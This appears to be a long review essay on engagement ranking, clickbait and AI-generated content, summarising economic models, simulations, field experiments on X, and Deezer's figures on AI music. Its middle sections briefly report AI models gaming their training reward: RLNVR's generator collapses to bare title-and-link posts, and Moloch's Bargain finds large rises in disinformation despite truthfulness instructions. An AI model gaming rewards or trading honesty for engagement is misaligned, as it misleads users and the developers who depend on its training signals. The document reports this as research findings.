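| All quality | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 15% |
| Some of each | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 30% |
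| All gaming | 0 | 1.20 | −0.60 | 1.20 | 0% |

Gaming raises engagement with less effort than improving quality does, but the user will tolerate at most two units of gaming for each unit of quality. So the creator does best by gaming up to that limit.

Each creator must also decide how much to spend. If one always spent 0.3, the other could win every time by spending slightly more, so neither can settle on a fixed amount. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 0.67, with every value equally likely, and adds twice as much gaming. A creator's chance of winning then always equals the amount spent, so the creators make no profit on average. The user gets exactly zero benefit from whichever post wins.

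In this example, the posts with the most gaming also have the highest quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever users are all alike and gaming costs something. If users differ in their tolerance for gaming, it holds separately among the posts aimed at each kind of user. The model therefore predicts content like a well-researched documentary with a lurid title.

The result depends on users, or the platform on their behalf, recognising a bad post before they open it. If users found out only afterwards, the all-gaming post in the table would beat its rival 60% of the time. People can't always judge a post in advance, as Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge, and clickbait exists largely for that reason.

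### When gaming becomes more expensive

In this model, the average quality of what people consume falls when gaming becomes harder, as the same two-creator example shows.

| Cost of gaming (k) | Average quality of the recommended post | Average gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Creators have to game platforms' ranking formulas to compete, so when gaming takes more effort, they put less into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might raise quality by publishing their formulas, as X has done, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them.

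But the user's benefit is zero in every row, because gaming falls along with quality. If effortless posts are worth something to the user, making gaming harder can even help the user. With b = 0.5, doubling k from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the average quality of the recommended post from 0.28 to 0.10 but raises the user's average benefit from 0.01 to 0.04. The theorem is about quality, which is only one part of a good post, so it gives little reason to make gaming easier for users' sake.

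Even when gaming takes creators no effort, quality can be low. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with many kinds of users, who differ so much in their tolerance for gaming that each creator has to aim at one kind. Each creator therefore competes for a small part of the audience and invests little in quality. With N kinds of users, average quality is at most 1/N when the platform ranks by engagement, compared with 2/3 if it could rank by quality. In some of these cases, ranking by engagement also produces less engagement than ranking by quality would. In their example, this can't happen if all users are alike.

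### Random recommendation

Immorlica and colleagues also compare engagement ranking with a platform that picks at random from the posts a user would accept. If all users are alike and b is above zero, random recommendation always serves them better. With b = 0.5 and k = 0.25, the user gets 0.5 from a random post and 0.01 from the post ranked first by engagement.

Creators on the random platform make no effort, because effort wouldn't improve their chances. Users are better off there only because they mildly enjoy effortless posts and no longer have to put up with gaming. If they get nothing from effortless posts, their benefit is zero under both systems. If users differ in tolerance, either system can be better for them. The comparison shows how completely competition for engagement can use up what people would have enjoyed, but it is a poor argument for randomizing a real feed, because people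 would lose the posts that took work.

### A hundred creators

The game also roughly shows what happens when more people start posting. The table applies the general formula from *Clickbait vs. Quality* to the same example, with b = 0 and k = 0.25.

| Creators | Average quality of posts made | Average quality of the recommended post |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.34 |

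With 100 competitors, each has a small chance of winning, and about 93 of them spend less than a thousandth of the prize's value. What creators make becomes much worse than what viewers see, which supports the finite-attention argument that most bad content goes unwatched. But the calculation assumes that everyone follows the same strategy and makes one post, so it can't represent a producer who makes 50 videos a week and learns from each.

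Lower production costs alone don't lead to slop in this game. If a new tool halved the cost of both quality and gaming, competing creators would produce twice as much of each. Quality would suffer only if something else changed, such as the number of creators or users' ability to recognise a bad post.

### Angry tweets and likes

To test whether quality and gaming rise together, Immorlica and colleagues used an existing survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. They used the author's anger, which participants rated from 0 to 4, as the measure of gaming, and the number of likes as the measure of quality.

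Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but only slightly. The rank correlation was 0.131 in the personalised feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. It was somewhat higher for political tweets than for others, and close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed.

This is weak support for the theory, mainly because likes are themselves a form of engagement. If outrage is simply popular, angry tweets will get more likes even if nobody put extra work into writing them. Immorlica and colleagues also found positive correlations between likes and many other emotions, including pleasant ones, which suggests that emotional tweets get more likes in general.

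### A model without clickbait

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) reaches a much more favourable view of platforms because it leaves out gaming. In its model, a post's quality is the creator's ability multiplied by effort. Creators want to be seen, and the platform can make exposure depend on quality, so it can reward good work with an audience.

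A platform where creators compete for engagement profits most by showing people some posts that aren't worth their time, because creators work harder when they can win a larger audience. Creators just above a certain ability get substantial exposure, while those below it, who would include makers of low-effort clips, get none.

Chen and colleagues assume that the platform can reward quality itself, while Immorlica and colleagues assume that it rewards a signal that creators can raise by gaming. X's published formula adds up predicted reactions, which is closer to what Immorlica and colleagues assume. YouTube's viewer surveys are an attempt to move towards rewarding quality itself. Each model is built on an assumption about how far ranking rewards gaming, so the answer for engagement ranking has to come from evidence about real feeds.

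### Adding a generator

Unlike these two models, the one in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) includes AI. On its platform, people can make a picture by hand or have a generator make one for free. The pictures are all variations on a single subject, such as a dog playing with a tennis ball. Each creator prefers one kind of picture and makes that kind when working by hand. The generator produces a random kind, and it makes some kinds more often than viewers want.

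All pictures are equally good in this model. "Slop" here means a mix of pictures that no longer matches what viewers want, so the model can't show whether AI pictures are ugly or false.

A creator's pay depends on how scarce a picture is:

pay = (1 − s) × (D/S)^a

Here s is the platform's share of revenue, D is the share of viewers who prefer that kind of picture, S is the share of pictures of that kind, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If viewers want more of a kind than the platform has, D/S is above 1 and the pay is higher.

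Chaimanowong works through a case with two equally popular kinds of content, illustrated here with pictures of Shibas and greyhounds. Half the viewers and half the creators prefer Shibas, and the other half prefer greyhounds. The generator draws Shibas 90% of the time. The value of a is ½, a picture earns 1 when the mix matches demand, and making one by hand costs 1.

If the platform does nothing, 95% of creators use the generator and only 14% of the pictures show greyhounds. A greyhound picture earns 1.87 because it is scarce, which leaves 0.87 after the cost of drawing it. A generated picture also earns 0.87 on average, so the few creators who still draw greyhounds have no reason to switch. The platform's revenue is about 8% lower than it would be with an even mix.

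In this model, the generator hurts artists who don't use it if their work resembles what it makes most often, and helps them if it rarely imitates their work. Someone who draws Shibas now earns 0.76 per picture, less than the picture costs to make, while someone who draws greyhounds earns nearly twice as much as before.

### Why a bonus can't quite restore the mix

Chaimanowong assumes that the platform can't tell which pictures are generated, and proposes a bonus for every picture that earns more than a set amount. Scarce kinds earn the most, so the bonus encourages people to make them. The table shows the results for the dog example, including those for a direct bonus for greyhounds, which is explained below.

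| | Greyhound pictures | Creators using the generator |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 14% | 95% |
| Bonus of 0.6 for high-earning pictures | 28% | 80% |
| Bonus of 1.11 for every greyhound picture | 50% | 56% |

In Chaimanowong's calculation, a platform that keeps 85% of revenue profits most from a bonus of about 0.6. It doesn't aim for an even mix because the larger bonus needed for one would cost more than it brought in.

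By Chaimanowong's "AI-slop" lemma, no bonus of this kind can restore the original mix exactly unless the generator's output already matches demand. If a bonus did restore the mix, every picture would earn the same amount, so either all or none would qualify for the bonus. A generated picture would therefore earn as much as a handmade one and cost nothing to make, so every creator would switch to the generator. The mix would then become whatever the generator produces, which contradicts the assumption that the original mix had been restored.

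The lemma covers only bonuses with a revenue threshold, so it doesn't rule out other payment schemes. Even threshold bonuses can bring the mix as close to the original as the platform likes. In the dog example, a platform that could recognise greyhounds and paid 1.11 for each picture of one would restore the even mix exactly. Viewers would then get the variety they wanted, but human work would not return to its old level, because more than half of the creators would still be using the generator.

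The proof also requires that generation cost nothing, that viewers value handmade and generated pictures equally, and that creators care only about money from the platform. If the platform could reliably identify handmade pictures and pay a bonus of at least 1 for each, creators would have no financial reason to switch. Creators also earn money from other sources. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm EMARKETER that platform payouts will make up 24.4% of American creators' social media revenue in 2026, and sponsored content 59%. A sponsor who wants a particular artist may not accept a generated substitute.

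### Conditions for coexistence

In Chaimanowong's model, human work survives without a bonus only if the scarcest kind of picture on an entirely AI-generated platform would earn more than the average picture there by at least the cost of making one by hand. In the dog example, this condition fails once the generator draws greyhounds about 14% of the time. A better generator can therefore drive out all handmade work even though it still serves greyhound lovers badly. When the generator draws greyhounds 20% of the time, the platform earns the most by paying no bonus and letting everyone use AI.

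In *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (2024), Fan Yao and colleagues modelled human creators competing with an AI system for an audience, and found that human and generated content can coexist in a stable balance. Their model covers different topics, such as sport and music, while Chaimanowong's covers variations within one topic. Both models leave room for human creators where the generator serves the audience poorly. Neither can show how much room, because that depends on how good the generator is and how fast it improves.

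Generators also learn from human work. Chaimanowong simulated ten periods, training a new generator in each one on the platform's content from the period before. Most viewers' tastes clustered around two separate points, but without a bonus, content gradually moved into the empty space between them. By the last period, the platform's revenue was 0.705 out of a possible 0.9. The most profitable of the bonuses tried raised it to 0.876, or 0.801 after subtracting the bonus's cost.

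A good post can also help rivals who use AI to imitate or adapt it. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) shows that in that situation there may be no set of effort levels that every creator would keep to. This can happen under two common rules, whether the best post gets all the attention or attention is divided in proportion to quality. One creator might do less and rely on the others' work, which would give the others reason to change their own effort. The result points to instability more than decline, because better shared material also makes each creator's own effort more productive.

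### Twenty rounds of rewriting

Simulations use actual text instead of formulas. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates websites that keep rewriting their pages to rank well with an AI system. It covers six areas: retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate. Each area has 20 queries, with five to ten documents per query, and runs for 20 rounds.

In every round, one language model ranked the documents. A statistical model then compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and the number of quotations, and picked the five that best separated the two groups. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the lower-ranked documents to bring those five features closer to those of the top 10%. A third language model, from another company, scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

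At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to have slightly higher quality scores. This correlation weakened in all six areas, by an average of 0.068. In news, it fell from 0.164 to 0.060. When Gao and colleagues had documents rewritten towards random targets in three of the areas, the correlation fell much less or rose slightly. The weakening therefore seems to come more from trying to rank higher than from rewriting itself. This is consistent with Goodhart's law, though the ranking was only a weak guide to quality to begin with.

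The documents hardly got worse, and they didn't become much more alike. Average quality stayed nearly the same in several areas and rose in retail. The set-up partly explains these results, because the rewriting model was told to keep the facts and invent nothing. An audit found that 93% of rewrites passed every check and 3.4% contained fabrications. The experiment mostly changed presentation, so it couldn't show what happens when creators also spend less on research. The audience was also a language model, so the results are more relevant to AI search than to a video feed.

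In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models on what simulated audiences preferred. In their social media test, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. That large a relative increase can start from a low base, and simulated readers may respond to different things than people do. But the result suggests that telling a model to be honest may not be enough if its training rewards whatever draws a reaction.

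### Training a generator on real engagement

Slop producers already copy whatever has done well. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a way to train the model itself to favor what does well. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well, to teach a small language model to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky.

They first collected posts in which people had linked to articles and gave each one a score:

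score = 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + 1 × likes

They then subtracted the author's usual score, based on up to five recent posts with links, from each post's score so that famous accounts wouldn't dominate. A post with 10 reposts, 5 replies and 40 likes scores 150. If its author usually scores 100, the post counts as 50 above normal.

A new draft has no likes yet, and publishing thousands of drafts to collect some would be impractical, so Krishnan and Evans compare each draft with the old posts. They multiply its similarity to each post by that post's success, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and use the highest product as the reward. A draft with a similarity of 0.8 to a post with a success of 0.9 gets a reward of at least 0.72. A similarity of 0.95 to a mediocre post with a success of 0.5 gives a product of only 0.475.

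The model wrote eight drafts at a time and learned from the differences between their rewards. The drafts varied for about 80 steps, but after step 100 the model had converged on a shortcut, and all eight were the same, just the article's title and a link. Their rewards were then identical too, which left nothing to learn from. When Krishnan and Evans added penalties for repetition and other faults, the penalties outweighed the rewards and the model began to output its own instructions. They got better results by reducing the penalties and adding a short phase of training on harder examples. After that phase, one post included the line "That's like buying 3.9 billion cookies!" about DoorDash's $3.9 billion purchase of Deliveroo.

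The model had only half a billion parameters, small even for 2025, so a larger one might not fail in the same ways. Krishnan and Evans left a full evaluation for later work, and their training never measured how people reacted to the model's own posts. The reward also doesn't account for why an old post succeeded. If the post spread because its author was first with the news, a draft that imitates its wording gets the same reward even if it contains no news.

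## Does engagement ranking promote what people do not value?

Critics of engagement-based ranking often combine three claims: that it changes what people see, that the result isn't what they say they want, and that it changes their opinions or feelings. Any of these could be true without the others. Since 2023, researchers have tested all three on live feeds, mostly on X, using surveys, browser extensions and, in one case, more than a thousand AI agents.

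### Potato chips and salad

Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can go wrong even on a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. In their example, a guest at a party finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted a refill.

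Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a considered self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one before the considered self has a chance to object. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending that time on something else.
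- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the considered self is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the considered self would like to leave, but the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each wastes time worth W. Adding the phases together gives

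Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative. The table applies the formulas to four invented feeds, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
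| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe only the items viewed, so the second and third feeds look almost equally successful, even though one doubles the user's benefit and the other removes nine-tenths of it. The last feed drives the user away. A company that gradually made its feed harder to put down would see use rise steadily until users left. Testing two versions of the feed against each other would not warn the company if the test measured only behaviour.

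Content that keeps people viewing can still be good for them. Suppose more moreish items are also more valuable, so that v = 2 + p. The user then does best when p is about 0.68, viewing 12 items for a net benefit of 14.7, more than the original feed provides. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.95, where the user views nearly 30 items for no net benefit. A platform that raises p to increase engagement therefore improves the feed until p reaches about 0.68, then makes it worse.

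The model treats the considered self's judgment as the user's real preference, though someone who enjoys an idle hour of videos might disagree. It also assumes that people can estimate what a visit will be worth before they open the app. On a real feed, the gap between engagement and benefit depends on p and q, which no platform can infer from session length.

### What ranking adds to a feed

Researchers usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then shuffled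 the two sets together and asked the user about every tweet.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary among tweets in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 SD would put the average ranked tweet at about the 59th percentile of that feed.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
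| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 SD |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

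The ranked tweets left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the increase in happiness but a decrease in the three negative emotions, because platforms test whether their ranking brings users back.

Because both sets came from the same users, the comparison controls for whom they followed. Earlier studies had often found that emotional posts drew more engagement without ruling out that people simply followed emotional accounts. A similar problem affected the claim that YouTube's recommendations led people to extreme videos. Later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

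In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred American X users (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often and posts from entertainment accounts 21.5% more often. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3% more likely. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so these differences come from both the wider range of posts available and how X orders them.

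People's own habits also shape a ranked feed, which makes it hard to isolate what the platform contributes. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced people with 1,120 accounts run by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 14 personas based on census and political survey data and gave each one to 80 accounts. For 24 days from the 2024 US election, each account browsed both feeds in ten-minute sessions. Together they logged more than 200,000 post views.

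The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological one. Left-leaning posts got no significant boost overall, and right-leaning personas saw fewer of them. Changing an account's apparent age, gender or location made little difference on average but mattered for some personas.

These agents could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on, but they couldn't write replies. X's feed evidently favours polarizing posts even for accounts that never argue with anyone. An audit with agents can't determine whether people would have wanted those posts.

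### A louder minority

Ranking can also promote extreme material because some people react more than others, even when it doesn't exploit anyone's impulses. To study this, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site, described in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Participants saw a ranked list of up to ten articles, clicked on one, and could then highlight it, which was similar to liking it. A click added 1 to the article's popularity, and a highlight added a bonus that the researchers could set from 0 to 100. The most popular articles moved up the list for the next reader.

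People with stronger political views highlighted more. Suppose 80 moderate readers and 20 extreme ones each click on an article they agree with, and the moderates highlight 5% of the time and the extreme readers 20%. If each click earns one popularity point and highlights earn none, the extreme readers supply 20% of the points. If each highlight earns a bonus of 100 points, they supply 47%. The articles they agree with then rise in the ranking, and moderate readers, who tend to click on whatever is near the top, read more of them.

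D'Ignazi and colleagues then ran the site with hundreds of people in two versions. One ignored highlights and gave everyone the same list. The other rewarded highlights heavily and gave left, centre and right readers separate lists. In the second version, people clicked on more extreme articles, and left and right readers differed more in what they read. The experiment changed both features at once, so only the accompanying simulations can separate their effects. It measured what people clicked on, but not whether their opinions changed.

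### What people say they want

Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. On average, users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, but they preferred the chronological selection of political tweets, which suggests that ranking did a reasonable job with everything else. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so ranking increased use even though it selected political tweets that users said they wanted less.

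Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether X's feed reflects what people care about in life. Stanford HAI publicized their study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users rated how important they found 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. The researchers then used a language model to label the values in posts from accounts these users followed, and worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed.

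The posts of followed accounts broadly matched people's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. The values that ranking promoted correlated negatively with people's own (−0.150). This mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.229) and close to zero for Republicans (−0.041). A replication found a similar mismatch for Democrats (−0.199) but a slight match for Republicans (0.037). The evidence of a mismatch is therefore fairly solid for Democrats and doubtful for Republicans.

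Ranking gave the largest boosts to posts about following rules, tradition and the security of society, and it held back posts about caring and dependability. But people can want to read posts that don't match their values. For example, someone who puts caring first may still want to read about crime. All these correlations are modest on a scale from −1 to 1.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies matched their values much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.070). If people reply to posts that offend them and X treats a reply as strong interest, it will show them more such posts. Stanford HAI's statement that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with is too broad, because it doesn't describe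 likes or reposts.

The evidence about replies is also thin. The study recorded 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of reactions, or about 65 if that share holds for the labelled ones. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. The agents in the 2024 audit wrote no replies, so their own replies can't explain the polarizing posts they saw, though other people's replies might.

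X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, partly confirmed the explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait in people's feeds. He added that X had given predicted replies on friends' posts a "15x boost" the month before, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The August code raises that weight from 5 to 20, so he may have been loosely describing an increase of 15 as "15x". His post, as 404 Media quotes it, gives no data on the drop in ragebait.

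*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* comes closer to testing the distinction between impulse and considered choice. In this experiment, some people received recommendations based on what they wanted at the time, and others received recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt that their time was less well spent, would have paid less for the service, and were less inclined to use it again. That last result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the considered self decides whether to open the app. A defender of engagement ranking could fairly say that the greater enjoyment also matters, since it is harder to dismiss as a mistake.

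### When people choose for themselves

Survey answers may not predict what people will do, and people may give answers that sound respectable. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found feeds based on their stated preferences more satisfying and more "socially appropriate". It is hard to know how much their sense of what was appropriate influenced how satisfied they said they were.

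Milli and colleagues simulated a feed made of the tweets each user said they wanted most. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and readers felt happier. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other political side. The feed also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

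This may be partly because there were so few tweets to choose from. Each simulated feed took its ten tweets from about 20, and X's ranking had already selected around half of those. People might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

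*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that ranking feeds by users' stated values produced very different feeds from ranking by engagement. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds ranked by values could become "value echo chambers".

### Whether the feed changes people

The largest early tests took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved some users to a chronological feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Many readers took this as evidence that ranking has little political influence.

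Gauthier and colleagues pointed out that the 2020 study had only switched ranking off. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Since 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the experiment could also test the effect of switching ranking on. In the table, positive numbers for opinions mean more conservative positions.

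| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X and engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| All opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Opposition to investigations of Trump | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

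Switching ranking off had no statistically significant effects, while switching it on changed opinions slightly but noticeably. For example, 25.2% of those who moved to the ranked feed called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to people on the ranked feed starting to follow conservative activists and continuing to follow them afterwards. Turning the ranking off doesn't undo this, because those accounts also appear in a chronological feed. If this explanation is right, the 2020 study could have found no effect even though ranking had influenced people earlier. But people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may also react differently from everyone else. The researchers adjusted for age, education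 and other background facts, but acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for personality.

People who switched to the ranked feed used X more, but their life satisfaction didn't measurably change. Life satisfaction is an imprecise measure of a feed's effects, but the result provides no evidence that the extra time did people much good.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left the ranking on and changed only how much people saw of one kind of post. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. These made up about a tenth of the posts participants saw. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users took part for ten days, and their feeds were left unchanged for the first three. The extension then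 moved these posts far down the feed for some participants, who saw 91% fewer of them. It added more to the feeds of others, who saw 23% more.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. Seeing fewer of these posts also made people feel less angry and sad while scrolling, but that effect had disappeared by the final survey.

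It isn't clear why this experiment changed feelings towards the other party when Gauthier and colleagues' did not. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the most hostile posts, while Gauthier and colleagues switched the whole feed, which changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues also ran their study in the months before a presidential election and surveyed people the day after the study ended. The size of the change to the feed can't be the whole explanation, since adding only 23% more hostile posts had about as much effect as removing nearly all of them.

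Their results on engagement complicate the usual criticism of platforms. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile ones drew no more than moderate ones. Moving hostile posts down the feed had no significant effect on how much people liked, shared or used X, so a platform may be able to show fewer of them without losing engagement. However, the differences in likes and shares all pointed towards hostility raising engagement, and one was large. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. A bigger study might find that showing fewer hostile posts reduces engagement.

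None of these experiments changed everyone's feed at once, so none could show how creators or whole audiences would respond. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated such a change using retweets in Italian political and news debates from 2018 to 2022. When every simulated user got a chronological feed, users retweeted somewhat less, spread their attention over more sources, and split less sharply into separate audiences. But the model takes the posts of politicians and news outlets as given, so it too leaves out any change in what creators make.

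### From political posts to generated clips

Nearly all of this evidence is about political posts, or about feeds that researchers studied mainly for their politics. The audits and field experiments on X collected their data between February 2023 and November 2024, before X rebuilt its ranking system. None of these studies was designed to compare AI-generated posts with human ones. Some of the posts were probably generated, but nobody counted them, so applying the results to slop requires judging which of the explanations would also apply to it.

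The argument about angry replies should apply to a generated video of a fake coup or a fabricated quotation from a politician, since people would argue about these as they do about real ones. It fits a generated kitten poorly, because most people who react to the kitten presumably like it, and Epstein and colleagues found that likes match people's values fairly well. Milli and colleagues' results also suggest that ranking suits people better when the subject isn't politics. On this evidence, critics have a stronger case against ranked political slop than against ranked slop in general.

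D'Ignazi and colleagues' explanation may apply more widely, because it requires only that some people react much more than others. If a small group comments on every generated picture of a soldier or a saint, a ranking that rewards comments could show those pictures to people who would never have looked for them. None of these studies tested this. X and TikTok also predict each user's reactions separately, which should limit how much one group's taste affects what others see.

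Kleinberg and colleagues' model comes close to describing an endless run of short videos that start by themselves, and it isn't about politics. Applying it to slop would require finding out whether AI-generated clips are harder to stop watching than human-made clips of the same value, which no study of X can show. The model also assumes that at least one of the user's two selves is awake, but people are often asleep while Adavia Davis's sleep documentaries play. Those viewers may be perfectly satisfied, but the hours recorded would still greatly overstate how much they wanted to watch.

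## How much attention does generated content take, and from whom?

Published estimates of how much online content is AI-generated run from about half a percent to 81%. Detectors and definitions differ, but so do the things people count. News reports often confuse four of them:

- Share of uploads: how much of the newly posted material AI made.
- Share of items shown: how much of what reaches people's screens AI made, whether or not they react to it.
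- Share of time spent: how much of people's watching, reading or listening goes to AI-generated content.
- Share of income: how much of what platforms pay out goes to its makers.

The number of clips uploaded can be a poor guide to how much attention they receive. One popular clip can reach more people than 10,000 others combined.

### Half the uploads, a few percent of the plays

The music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to the company press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). But these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, and it pays nothing for streams it identifies as fraudulent.

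| Quantity | AI-generated share on Deezer |
|---|---|
| New tracks | About 50% on peak days |
| Recommended tracks | Close to zero, because Deezer removes those it detects |
| Streams | 1% to 3% |
| Streams that earn royalties | About 0.2% to 0.5% |

The last row is a calculation. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8% of all Deezer's streams were fraudulent, which leaves 920 genuine streams out of every 1,000. Between 10 and 30 of the 1,000 are of AI tracks, and if 85% of these are fraudulent, 1.5 to 4.5 are genuine, or about 0.2% to 0.5% of all genuine streams. AI tracks' share of royalties is roughly the same, assuming every genuine stream earns the same amount. But 85% is Deezer's upper figure for fraud on AI tracks. At 70%, they could earn up to 1% of royalties. None of the rows gives the share of listening time, because streams count plays,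 not minutes.

By the same figures, AI tracks account for a minority of the fraud. Of every 1,000 streams, 80 are fraudulent, and AI tracks would supply only about 26 of those even if they made up 3% of all streams.

The 50% covers only new tracks, while the 3% covers plays of Deezer's whole catalogue, including decades of old songs, so the gap between them doesn't show that listeners have rejected AI music. New tracks by unknown human musicians presumably get few plays too. It would be fairer to compare plays of AI and human tracks that arrived in the same week. Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which holds down their share of plays.

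In November 2025, AI tracks made up about 0.5% of streams, and up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. That left about 0.15% of all streams as genuine listening to AI tracks. The later figures put that share between 0.15% and 0.45%, so it may have tripled or hardly changed.

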